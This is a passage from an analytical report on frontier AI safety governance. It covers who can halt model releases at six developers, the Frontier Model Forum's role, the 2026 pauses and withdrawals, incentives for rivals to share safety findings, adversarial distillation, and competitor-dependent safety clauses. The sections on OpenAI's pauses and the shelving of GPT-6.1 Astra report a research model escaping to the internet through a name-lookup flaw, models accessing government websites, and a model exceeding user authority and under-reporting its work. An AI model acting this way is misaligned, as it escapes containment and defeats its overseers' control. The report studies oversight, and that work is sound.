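In every company that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), senior executives or internal councils decide whether to release a model, and the staff who test it mostly advise them. OpenAI names the FMF in one of its frameworks as a source of feedback on which risks to consider. Anthropic mentions "industry groups" in its policy only as a way to argue for stricter rules. Neither company gives a forum a role in approving a release, granting an exception or restarting work after a pause.

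### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's frontier safety framework, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining whether the benefits justify them.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

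Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being a safety employee who can stop a release. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, which suggests the officer can refuse. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, or on who appoints or dismisses the officer, so outsiders can't tell whether the officer could stop a release the chief executive wanted.

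The testers have no such power, but Anthropic has made it harder for executives to ignore them quietly. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The board gets a summary of such complaints every quarter.

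Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. The FMF would probably not qualify, because it is funded by fees from Anthropic and five similar companies. Anthropic wants reviewers who are likely to be candid, and its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and success.

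### OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

At OpenAI, safety teams test a model, and a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee risk for European purposes.

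OpenAI's strongest power to stop a release is held at the top of the company, by the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release, even one allowed under the company's own thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power, so if leadership rejects its advice, only the committee can stop the release.

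The Preparedness Framework covers training as well as release. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI reorganised this system after the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The Financial Times reported that at the end of that month OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work among other teams. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

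The reorganisation may also affect what OpenAI gets from the FMF, though this is an inference. The FMF's channel depends on contact between specialists who work on the same danger at different companies. If a specialist's team no longer exists, a rival's warning may take longer to reach someone who can use it. OpenAI's governance framework lists the head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, but it is unclear whether that post still exists.

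OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the newer practice. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions and that the board committee may oversee them. It has not explained which reviews must go to either body, so people below both could make the final decision to let employees use a new model.

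### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a capability threshold. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may make the model generally available only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

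The February 2025 version named three bodies that could approve the response to an alert: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In spring 2025, Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. The chief operating officer and a senior director of responsibility co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

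Some people whose main job is safety may therefore share in the decision at Google, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend one. Google has not explained how its councils settle disagreements or whether a senior executive can overrule them, so it is unclear how much this difference matters. Google's framework also allows it to share information about a dangerous model with outside organisations so that others can learn from it. Google's findings could reach a forum this way, but this option gives the forum's findings no special standing in a Google council's decisions.

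### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other three members published frameworks in February 2025. The table shows the decision chain each described then, and later revisions may have moved powers between groups.

| | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Research and product teams, with outside experts for some risks | Staff run early benchmark tests, then a deeper assessment if the results call for one | A team that checks models against Amazon's thresholds |
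| **Who recommends** | Reviewers from several disciplines examine the remaining risk | Staff submit a written case for deployment | The testers report any crossed threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers |
| **Who approves** | A leadership team, which may also demand more tests or safeguards | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leadership |
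| **Board's part** | None stated | General oversight | None stated |
| **Can safety staff stop a release?** | No stated power | No stated power, but they can raise concerns anonymously | No stated power |

Microsoft's executives have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough and whether staff made an honest attempt to find out everything the model can do. That gives testers a reason to insist on thorough work. At Amazon, the head of model development is among the first to hear that a model has crossed a threshold, and probably has the most to lose from a delay. The security chief and the lawyers get the same report, so it would be difficult to hide.

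Companies have agreed more readily on what a framework should contain than on who should be able to stop a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability mechanisms and conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' policies share, but notes that each policy takes its own approach.

### Where forum work can enter

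OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allow for the kind of work a forum does. Only the first entry in the table below names the FMF. The last column is an inference about which FMF products would fit.

| Point of entry | What the company has written | Forum work that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat models** | OpenAI takes in feedback, "where appropriate", from "industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum" | Members' shared accounts of how attackers might use a model |
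| **Tests** | Anthropic's Risk Reports cover evaluations by its own staff and, "as appropriate", by external parties | Methods for capability assessments, and the Virology Capabilities Test |
| **Thresholds** | OpenAI considers "new industry best practices and standards" when it reviews its framework | The biosafety threshold of May 2025 |
| **Safeguards** | Anthropic uses "threat intelligence" to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that other members report, and the rating framework |
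| **Incident plans** | After an incident, OpenAI considers whether to contact outsiders "under any voluntary commitments" | The agreement on information sharing |

The entry on threat models is the most definite, but it commits OpenAI to very little. The company decides when the FMF's feedback is appropriate, and the FMF is one of several sources, alongside academics, independent experts and governments. The feedback can still affect safeguards. If the FMF persuades OpenAI that attackers could use a model in a way its staff had not considered, OpenAI may write new tests, which may later show that a model needs stronger safeguards.

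A rival's accident can also prompt a change in OpenAI's rules. The company reviews its governance framework at least once a year and considers factors including "other incidents affecting the industry", which would cover the Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches. However, OpenAI's list of ways it might learn of its own safety incidents includes monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, but not other developers. The list is not exhaustive, and a warning through the FMF would presumably reach the response team. Adding other developers to the list would be a simple improvement, because staff who received such a warning would then know they had to pass it on.

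Anthropic has been more explicit about sharing when writing about safeguards. In October 2024, it described plans for a rapid process "for sharing threat intelligence with relevant partners" as part of its response to jailbreaks. The plans were non-binding and came five months before the FMF agreement. Anthropic did not name the partners.

The forum's work has no stated role when executives decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh risk against benefit, and the officer settles questions about interpreting the policy. At OpenAI, leadership accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Neither company has to consult the FMF before making an exception, or show other members that it has fixed a fault before resuming training. The FMF has not asked for such a role.

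California's SB 53 may give the FMF's guidance more weight. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply, so if that document specifically promised to follow an FMF method, the promise would become enforceable, but a promise to incorporate feedback where appropriate would be almost impossible to break.

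### The June intervention over Fable and Mythos

The most drastic withdrawal of 2026 came in June, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline after the US government intervened. The evidence was a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. The companies' internal decision processes don't explain this withdrawal, because Anthropic's executives may have assessed the risk exactly as their policy requires, but officials disagreed and had the power to impose their conclusion.

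No forum is reported to have taken part in the decision. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure the jailbreak, which may be one reason companies began working on the problem soon afterwards. Anthropic published its draft severity scale in July, and the FMF released its rating framework in the autumn. Neither is known to be a response to the shutdown, but both address how to measure a jailbreak, which Anthropic and the officials had disagreed about.

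If the FMF's framework had existed in June, the two sides could have scored the jailbreak separately and seen where their scores differed. They might have found, for example, that they agreed on how easy the jailbreak was to use but not on how much it added to what attackers could already do. They would still have had to decide what rating justified a shutdown, which the FMF does not specify.

Later in June, after the intervention, the White House reportedly held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, and again no forum was reported to have played a part. Anthropic revised its policy on 8 July. The five changes it listed cover matters such as how one threshold is defined and how redactions are handled. None provides for a government order to withdraw a model, although such an order had just overridden every decision right the policy assigns.

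### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's own tests led to its first pause of the summer. In early August, it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release. It did not mention a forum or a rival developer.

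The restrictions soon spread. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that for two weeks OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity had to wait until they met the new standard.

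Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the pause that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A safety requirement was therefore holding up other departments' work. Because Glaese is an executive, her statement is evidence that the leadership backed the requirement, but it does not show that a safety team could have imposed it alone.

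On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the highest threshold, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the reason: with suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days later, but with stronger safeguards.

The September pause came after a research model in training exploited a flaw in the network's name-lookup settings on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Individual research teams don't have to build their own controls, and they presumably have less opportunity to delay a shutdown.

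OpenAI has not said who ordered either pause or who judged that work could resume. Under its framework, that would be the leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. In all the published accounts, the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests and incidents. Confidential information from an FMF member might have contributed, but OpenAI has not mentioned any.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what a user had authorised, or for telling the user what work it had done. Jain said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that there was a trade-off, because a model that keeps strictly within its limits may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult.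 GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a finished model because of its own safety standards. The person who explained the decision runs safety teams, and the reasons given were specific enough to suggest that test results mattered. It is still unclear whether Jain's staff recommended the decision, the leadership hesitated, or the board committee took part.

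OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. Days earlier, it had disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites, and executives of leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been awkward that week. The political pressure and the test results may both have influenced the decision, but the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

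There is no report of a forum taking part here either. The problem was the model's behavior, while the FMF's best-known threshold concerns how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model could pass every shared test of dangerous knowledge and still do more than its user permitted. For its guidance to matter in the next such decision, the FMF will need common tests of whether agents stay within their authority.

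### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July. In a post of 31 August, it disclosed that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the pause. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if no commitment applied, so the pause was probably discretionary. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant development decisions, so the officer and the chief executive probably took part, but this is an inference from the policy. The decision was most likely based on the breaches Anthropic had just found.

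OpenAI's announcement of 21 July indirectly influenced this decision by prompting the search that uncovered Anthropic's own breaches. The announcement was public, however, and nobody has reported that the FMF had a part in the search or the pause. Still, a forum could have made a difference more easily here than in any other decision described, because news of another developer's breach was enough to start the search.

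### Forum guidance as leverage or as a ceiling

Nonbinding guidance may still affect arguments inside a company. Suppose a tester at Marlow, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, wants two more weeks to try to break a new filter, and a product manager says she is being too cautious. If an FMF report recommends the test, the tester can answer that specialists from six competing companies, including the one the manager is afraid of losing to, consider it necessary. An executive who refuses the extra time then has to explain why Marlow should do less than its rivals have publicly recommended.

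The same report can work against her. If she asks for a test that the FMF has not recommended, the manager can object that Marlow already follows industry practice. The risk is greater when six companies have to accept a document, because it will tend to leave out whatever the least willing member opposes. There will also be no guidance at first on a new danger, which is when the tester most needs support.

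Both effects are plausible, but there is no direct evidence of either. Staff have spoken publicly about commercial pressure without discussing forums. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, the Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI employees that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. These accounts suggest that a tester would have benefited from outside support, but not that FMF guidance would have been enough.

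More recent criticism has the same gap. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that frontier companies were doing too little about the risks. ITPro reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state counts the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the case leads to the release of internal messages, they might show how product managers answered safety staff and whether anyone cited industry guidance.

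The decisions of 2026 offer some evidence against the worry that forum guidance becomes a ceiling on what companies do. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It also now trains frontier models without live internet access. None of the FMF's four technical reports of 2025 focused on either practice, so OpenAI went beyond the forum's main guidance. But it did so after serious incidents, and in a year without them, a manager might find it easier to argue that the existing guidance was enough.

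Companies can also influence each other's rules without a forum. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first in 2023, and that legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. A safety team that wants a stronger rule may therefore do better to point to a competitor that already has one than to cite a recommendation from the FMF. The competitor's practice shows that a company can follow the rule and still do business, which a recommendation cannot show.

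In early December OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on common capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. As a first condition, a developer would have to show that it could monitor its model's behaviour well enough. If other companies accepted this, Marlow's tester could argue that a release would break a shared commitment, which is harder to dismiss than advice. Her manager could equally argue that a model that met the condition was ready to launch.

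The outside assessors now starting work at OpenAI could help establish which argument prevails. They will have access to technical documents and be able to talk with researchers and engineers, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Their task is to study models and safeguards, but they could also record when staff cite FMF guidance, what those staff request based on it, and whether they get it.

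## How commercial rivalry limits what companies share

News of a safety problem is often useful to a competitor. A developer that reports a flaw in its filter to another company may be telling a rival for the same customers. The covered uses in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Reasons to withhold a finding

Tern, the hypothetical company that warned Marlow about a jailbreak, had reasons to keep quiet. The jailbreak had first defeated Tern's own filter, so the warning exposed a fault in Tern's product. If the news leaked before Tern fixed the filter, a customer choosing between the two companies might pick Marlow.

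Tern would give away more if it also sent the repair. Marlow's own safety framework doesn't allow it to launch until its filter works, so the repair might let it launch weeks earlier. A rival's safety technique therefore has more commercial value to a company the more strictly that company follows its safety framework.

Explaining a jailbreak well may also reveal how a model works. To show why the jailbreak succeeds, Tern's engineers might have to describe what their filter looks for and which examples they used to train it. The warning also creates a written record that could hurt Tern in a lawsuit, and its lawyers may be unsure what antitrust law allows it to share.

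Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports show how closely safety information and trade secrets overlap. Anthropic may redact the public version to protect its intellectual property, including details of its training methods, or to withhold dangerous information. In July 2026 it also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full report, because some information relevant to the risk assessment may be too sensitive to share across a growing company. Anthropic is unlikely to give competitors information that it withholds from much of its own staff.

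Sharing some findings hurts a company's competitive position much less than sharing others. A jailbreak that works on most models reveals little about Tern in particular. A training method that stops a model from helping attackers without annoying ordinary users is a selling point, so Tern would lose an advantage by sharing it.

### Sharing as a repeated game

Companies that expect to deal with each other for years may share even when each would gain by withholding today. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this.

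In each round, Tern and Marlow each have one finding and decide at the same time whether to share it. Sharing lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3.

| | Marlow shares | Marlow withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Tern shares** | Each gains 2 | Tern loses 1, Marlow gains 3 |
| **Tern withholds** | Tern gains 3, Marlow loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

In a single round, Tern does better by withholding information, whether or not Marlow shares. Marlow is in the same position, so neither shares, although both would be better off if they did.

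Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each company stops sharing for good if the other ever withholds. Let *w* be the value a company places on a gain next round relative to the same gain now. If both keep sharing, each receives 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, which equals 2/(1 − *w*). A company that withholds gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 2/(1 − *w*) is 3 or more, so *w* must be at least 1/3. A company can therefore value future gains much less than present ones and still have reason to share.

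Rivalry makes sharing harder to sustain. Suppose Tern also loses half of whatever Marlow gains, because Marlow's better product takes some of Tern's customers. Tern now loses 2.5 for each finding it shares, the original 1 plus half of Marlow's gain of 3. If both companies share, each gains only 0.5 per round, so *w* must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If a sender lost two-thirds of its rival's gain, it would lose 3 by sharing a finding, as much as it gains by receiving one, and the threat to stop would no longer give either company a reason to share.

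The value of the next round also depends on how likely it is to happen. If Tern sees a 20% chance that the arrangement will collapse before then, *w* can't exceed 0.8. Tern would still share in the first version of the game but not in the second. A company that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals soon would have a similar reason to stop sharing.

The model leaves out the harm that one company's accident can do to the whole industry. If an attacker used Marlow's AI model to shut down a power grid, the government might restrict Tern's models too. Suppose warning Marlow reduces Tern's expected loss from such restrictions by 1. Tern's net loss from sharing then falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and *w* need only be 0.5. If the reduction is 2.5 or more, Tern should warn Marlow even if Marlow never sends anything back.

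The model also leaves out other obstacles to sharing. Tern can punish Marlow for withholding only if it finds out, which may take years or never happen. In a forum of six, a company that stops sharing to punish one member also punishes the other four, unless it can send reports to selected members. A company with a much larger safety team may give far more than it receives. The model also leaves out harm to the public, so two companies could be content with an arrangement that leaves their users in danger.

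If rivalry works roughly like this, companies should share jailbreaks more readily than information about new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's account of the first year gives no example of members sharing information about new capabilities. This is only weak evidence for the prediction, because members may have considered such information too sensitive to mention.

### The adversarial distillation case

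The best-documented use of the FMF's channel concerns adversarial distillation, which costs its members money. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Stanford's Alpaca showed early on that this could work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which doesn't violate anyone's terms of service.

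The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on the subject describes several methods. A copier can ask the teacher to solve hard scientific problems and show its reasoning, then train a model on that reasoning. It can also ask the teacher to criticise another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades. Honest users make all these requests too, so developers can learn very little from a single prompt. They look instead for large volumes of such requests, but a copier who divides them among several companies may not stand out at any of them, which gives the companies a good technical reason to share what they observe.

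American developers had complained about the practice since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. The same day, Google reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, and the FMF published its brief. The timing suggests that the companies had already discussed the problem, but it doesn't establish that they coordinated their announcements.

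In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the FMF to detect these attempts. According to the Hindustan Times version, they wanted to identify who was responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed only its own participation, and the claim that Google and Anthropic took part comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. There is no public list of what the companies exchanged. Details of suspicious accounts, network addresses and repeated prompts would be the obvious things to share, but that is an inference.

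Two other claims rest on unnamed sources. One person said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The Decoder describes the same estimate as lost revenue rather than profit, and there is no published method for it. Other people said that uncertainty about antitrust law still limited what the companies shared. Meserole gave that account some support in his June testimony by calling clearer guidance on adversarial distillation "especially valuable".

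Meserole also told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation. None of the companies appears to have announced that information from a rival helped it stop a distillation campaign. By April, they had not published evidence of how much Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation. The effect of sharing on safety or revenue is therefore unknown.

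The safety argument against distillation is that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A model that copies Claude's skill at writing and running code may learn little of its reluctance to help an attacker. Most Chinese developers release their models openly, so anyone can download and run a distilled model without a company watching for misuse. Meserole adds that foreign governments could use distilled models against the United States.

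The commercial argument against distillation is that a company that copies a model's abilities can charge less because it did not pay to develop them. American developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, and they need customers to keep buying access to their models. Their rules on distillation also reflect commercial interests, since some developers let outsiders distil their models to build products that don't compete with them. If safety were the only concern, developers would check what safeguards a distilled model had, whether or not it competed with their own.

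The commercial and safety motives are probably both real, and the safety argument has become stronger as models have improved. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less capable models because they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, but it said distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. By that reasoning, copying a model is mainly a business problem until the model is capable enough to do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, at which point copying it also endangers the public.

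Rivalry may even encourage sharing in this case. If OpenAI helps Google block a copier, both lose less business to a Chinese competitor that isn't in the forum. A warning about OpenAI's own model could instead help Google and hurt OpenAI. The case shows that rivals can use the channel to share information when they have a common competitor, but it is much weaker evidence that they would share findings that would hurt only the company sharing them.

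The FMF agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Distillation fits most naturally under threats, which include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. Someone who uses a false identity to get round Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies seems to qualify. A customer who opens an account under their own name, asks ordinary questions and later trains a model on the answers is a harder case, because they broke the terms of service but their access was authorised. A trick that makes a model reveal hidden reasoning could count as a vulnerability. Distillation is not a capability of concern, because that category covers what a model can do.

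The agreement's text is private, so members may have settled this question. If they haven't, the FMF could limit sharing to campaigns that use deception or target dangerous abilities, and leave ordinary breaches of contract to each company's lawyers. That would keep the channel closer to its stated purpose and make it harder for critics to claim that it protects members' market.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

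Several companies' frontier safety frameworks also contain clauses that let the company accept more risk, or promise less, because of what its competitors do.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes its example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the danger.

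Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed language describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. It also divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which Anthropic now aims for but doesn't promise to achieve alone.

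Anthropic gave a collective-action argument for the change: if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to GovAI, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because it would then have to pause.

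Since version 3.0, the policy has also included an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The table shows the three situations the appendix covers in version 3.4. The last column is an inference about what information Anthropic would need. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

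| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | How close its competitors are |
| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | How well all their safeguards work |
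| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | What the safeguard is and what it costs |

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Rivalry is a large part of the reason. In the first situation, a competitor that wants Anthropic to keep waiting has a strong incentive to hide its progress. In the second, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. A forum is most likely to help in the third, because a company that shares an inexpensive and effective safeguard through the FMF would give Anthropic a reason under its own policy to adopt it.

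In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, focused on this clause. OpenAI appears never to have announced using it, and it is unclear whether the clause will survive the framework rewrite that began in August 2026.

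In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind similarly warned that it might not adopt the safeguards unless other developers adopted comparable ones. Meta took competitors into account less directly, by asking in its framework of the same month whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's own may no longer count as unique, even though it gives attackers a second tool.

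With a fixed baseline, a competitor's reckless release in 2026 doesn't make the next dangerous model look safer. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

In reply to Anthropic's reasoning, GovAI's researchers argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They argue that a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting that came with it. If acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they add, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling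 Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far it broke promises.

GovAI's researchers were nevertheless more positive once they had studied the policy closely. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. Anthropic has also made the competitor argument harder to use quietly. Its board and trust must approve reports that depend heavily on the argument. If Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by rivals' risks when the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

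The collective-action argument has some merit, but every developer can use it at once. Suppose Marlow releases a dangerous model with no filter. Tern then weakens its own filter but stays slightly more protective than Marlow, and a third company does the same relative to Tern. All three can say they responded to a competitor, and the least careful of them has set the standard. A clause that requires a company to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

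Companies want flexibility because safeguards take resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a less careful rival can avoid. OpenAI still stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, and says it did so despite losing ground to competitors. In early December, it proposed common thresholds, partly to keep cautious companies from being at a commercial disadvantage.

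### Safety research that companies don't publish

Companies also withhold safety research, but it is hard to measure how much. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams counted 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. They found some approaches that academics had explored but none of the three companies had published on. A count of published papers cannot show whether the companies did no work on these approaches or did the work and kept it private.

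The most specific evidence comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. An employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals' models. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind replied that it did not block papers about security vulnerabilities. Both sources were anonymous, so the report is a reason for concern but not proof of a general practice.

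Companies do publish some unflattering results. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported serious faults in their own models. Some research stays private for ordinary reasons, such as a weak result or a team too busy to write it up. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a company withheld any given paper to protect its business.

Some people who write about AI safety think companies would share more of their safety research through a closed channel. Journalists, customers and attackers can read a published paper, so a company's lawyers and press staff may refuse to approve it. They might let researchers send the same findings to five other safety teams under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers could also share half-finished results without spending months preparing them for publication.

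The FMF's work on dual-use prompts gives this view some support, because members did it under the sharing agreement and some of the results are too sensitive to publish. At least some useful safety work therefore seems to depend on a private channel, although non-members cannot judge the quality of that work.

But a closed channel removes only some of the reasons for secrecy. It helps with findings that would embarrass a company in public or help an attacker. It helps much less with training methods that give a company an advantage, because its competitors would receive them. For instance, DeepMind might have shown OpenAI the blocked paper on ChatGPT, but it would have found it harder to send OpenAI a comparison that favoured OpenAI's model over Gemini.

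A private channel could also reduce what companies publish. If Tern can tell its five main rivals about a new form of deception in its models, it may decide that is enough and never write the paper. Academics, government testers and smaller developers would then not see the research, and nobody outside the group could check it. The FMF could limit this loss by asking members to publish shared research after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless they give a specific safety reason to keep it private. Commercial advantage would not count as a reason, so members would probably resist the rule most for work they want to keep from rivals.

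## What antitrust law lets rival developers agree on

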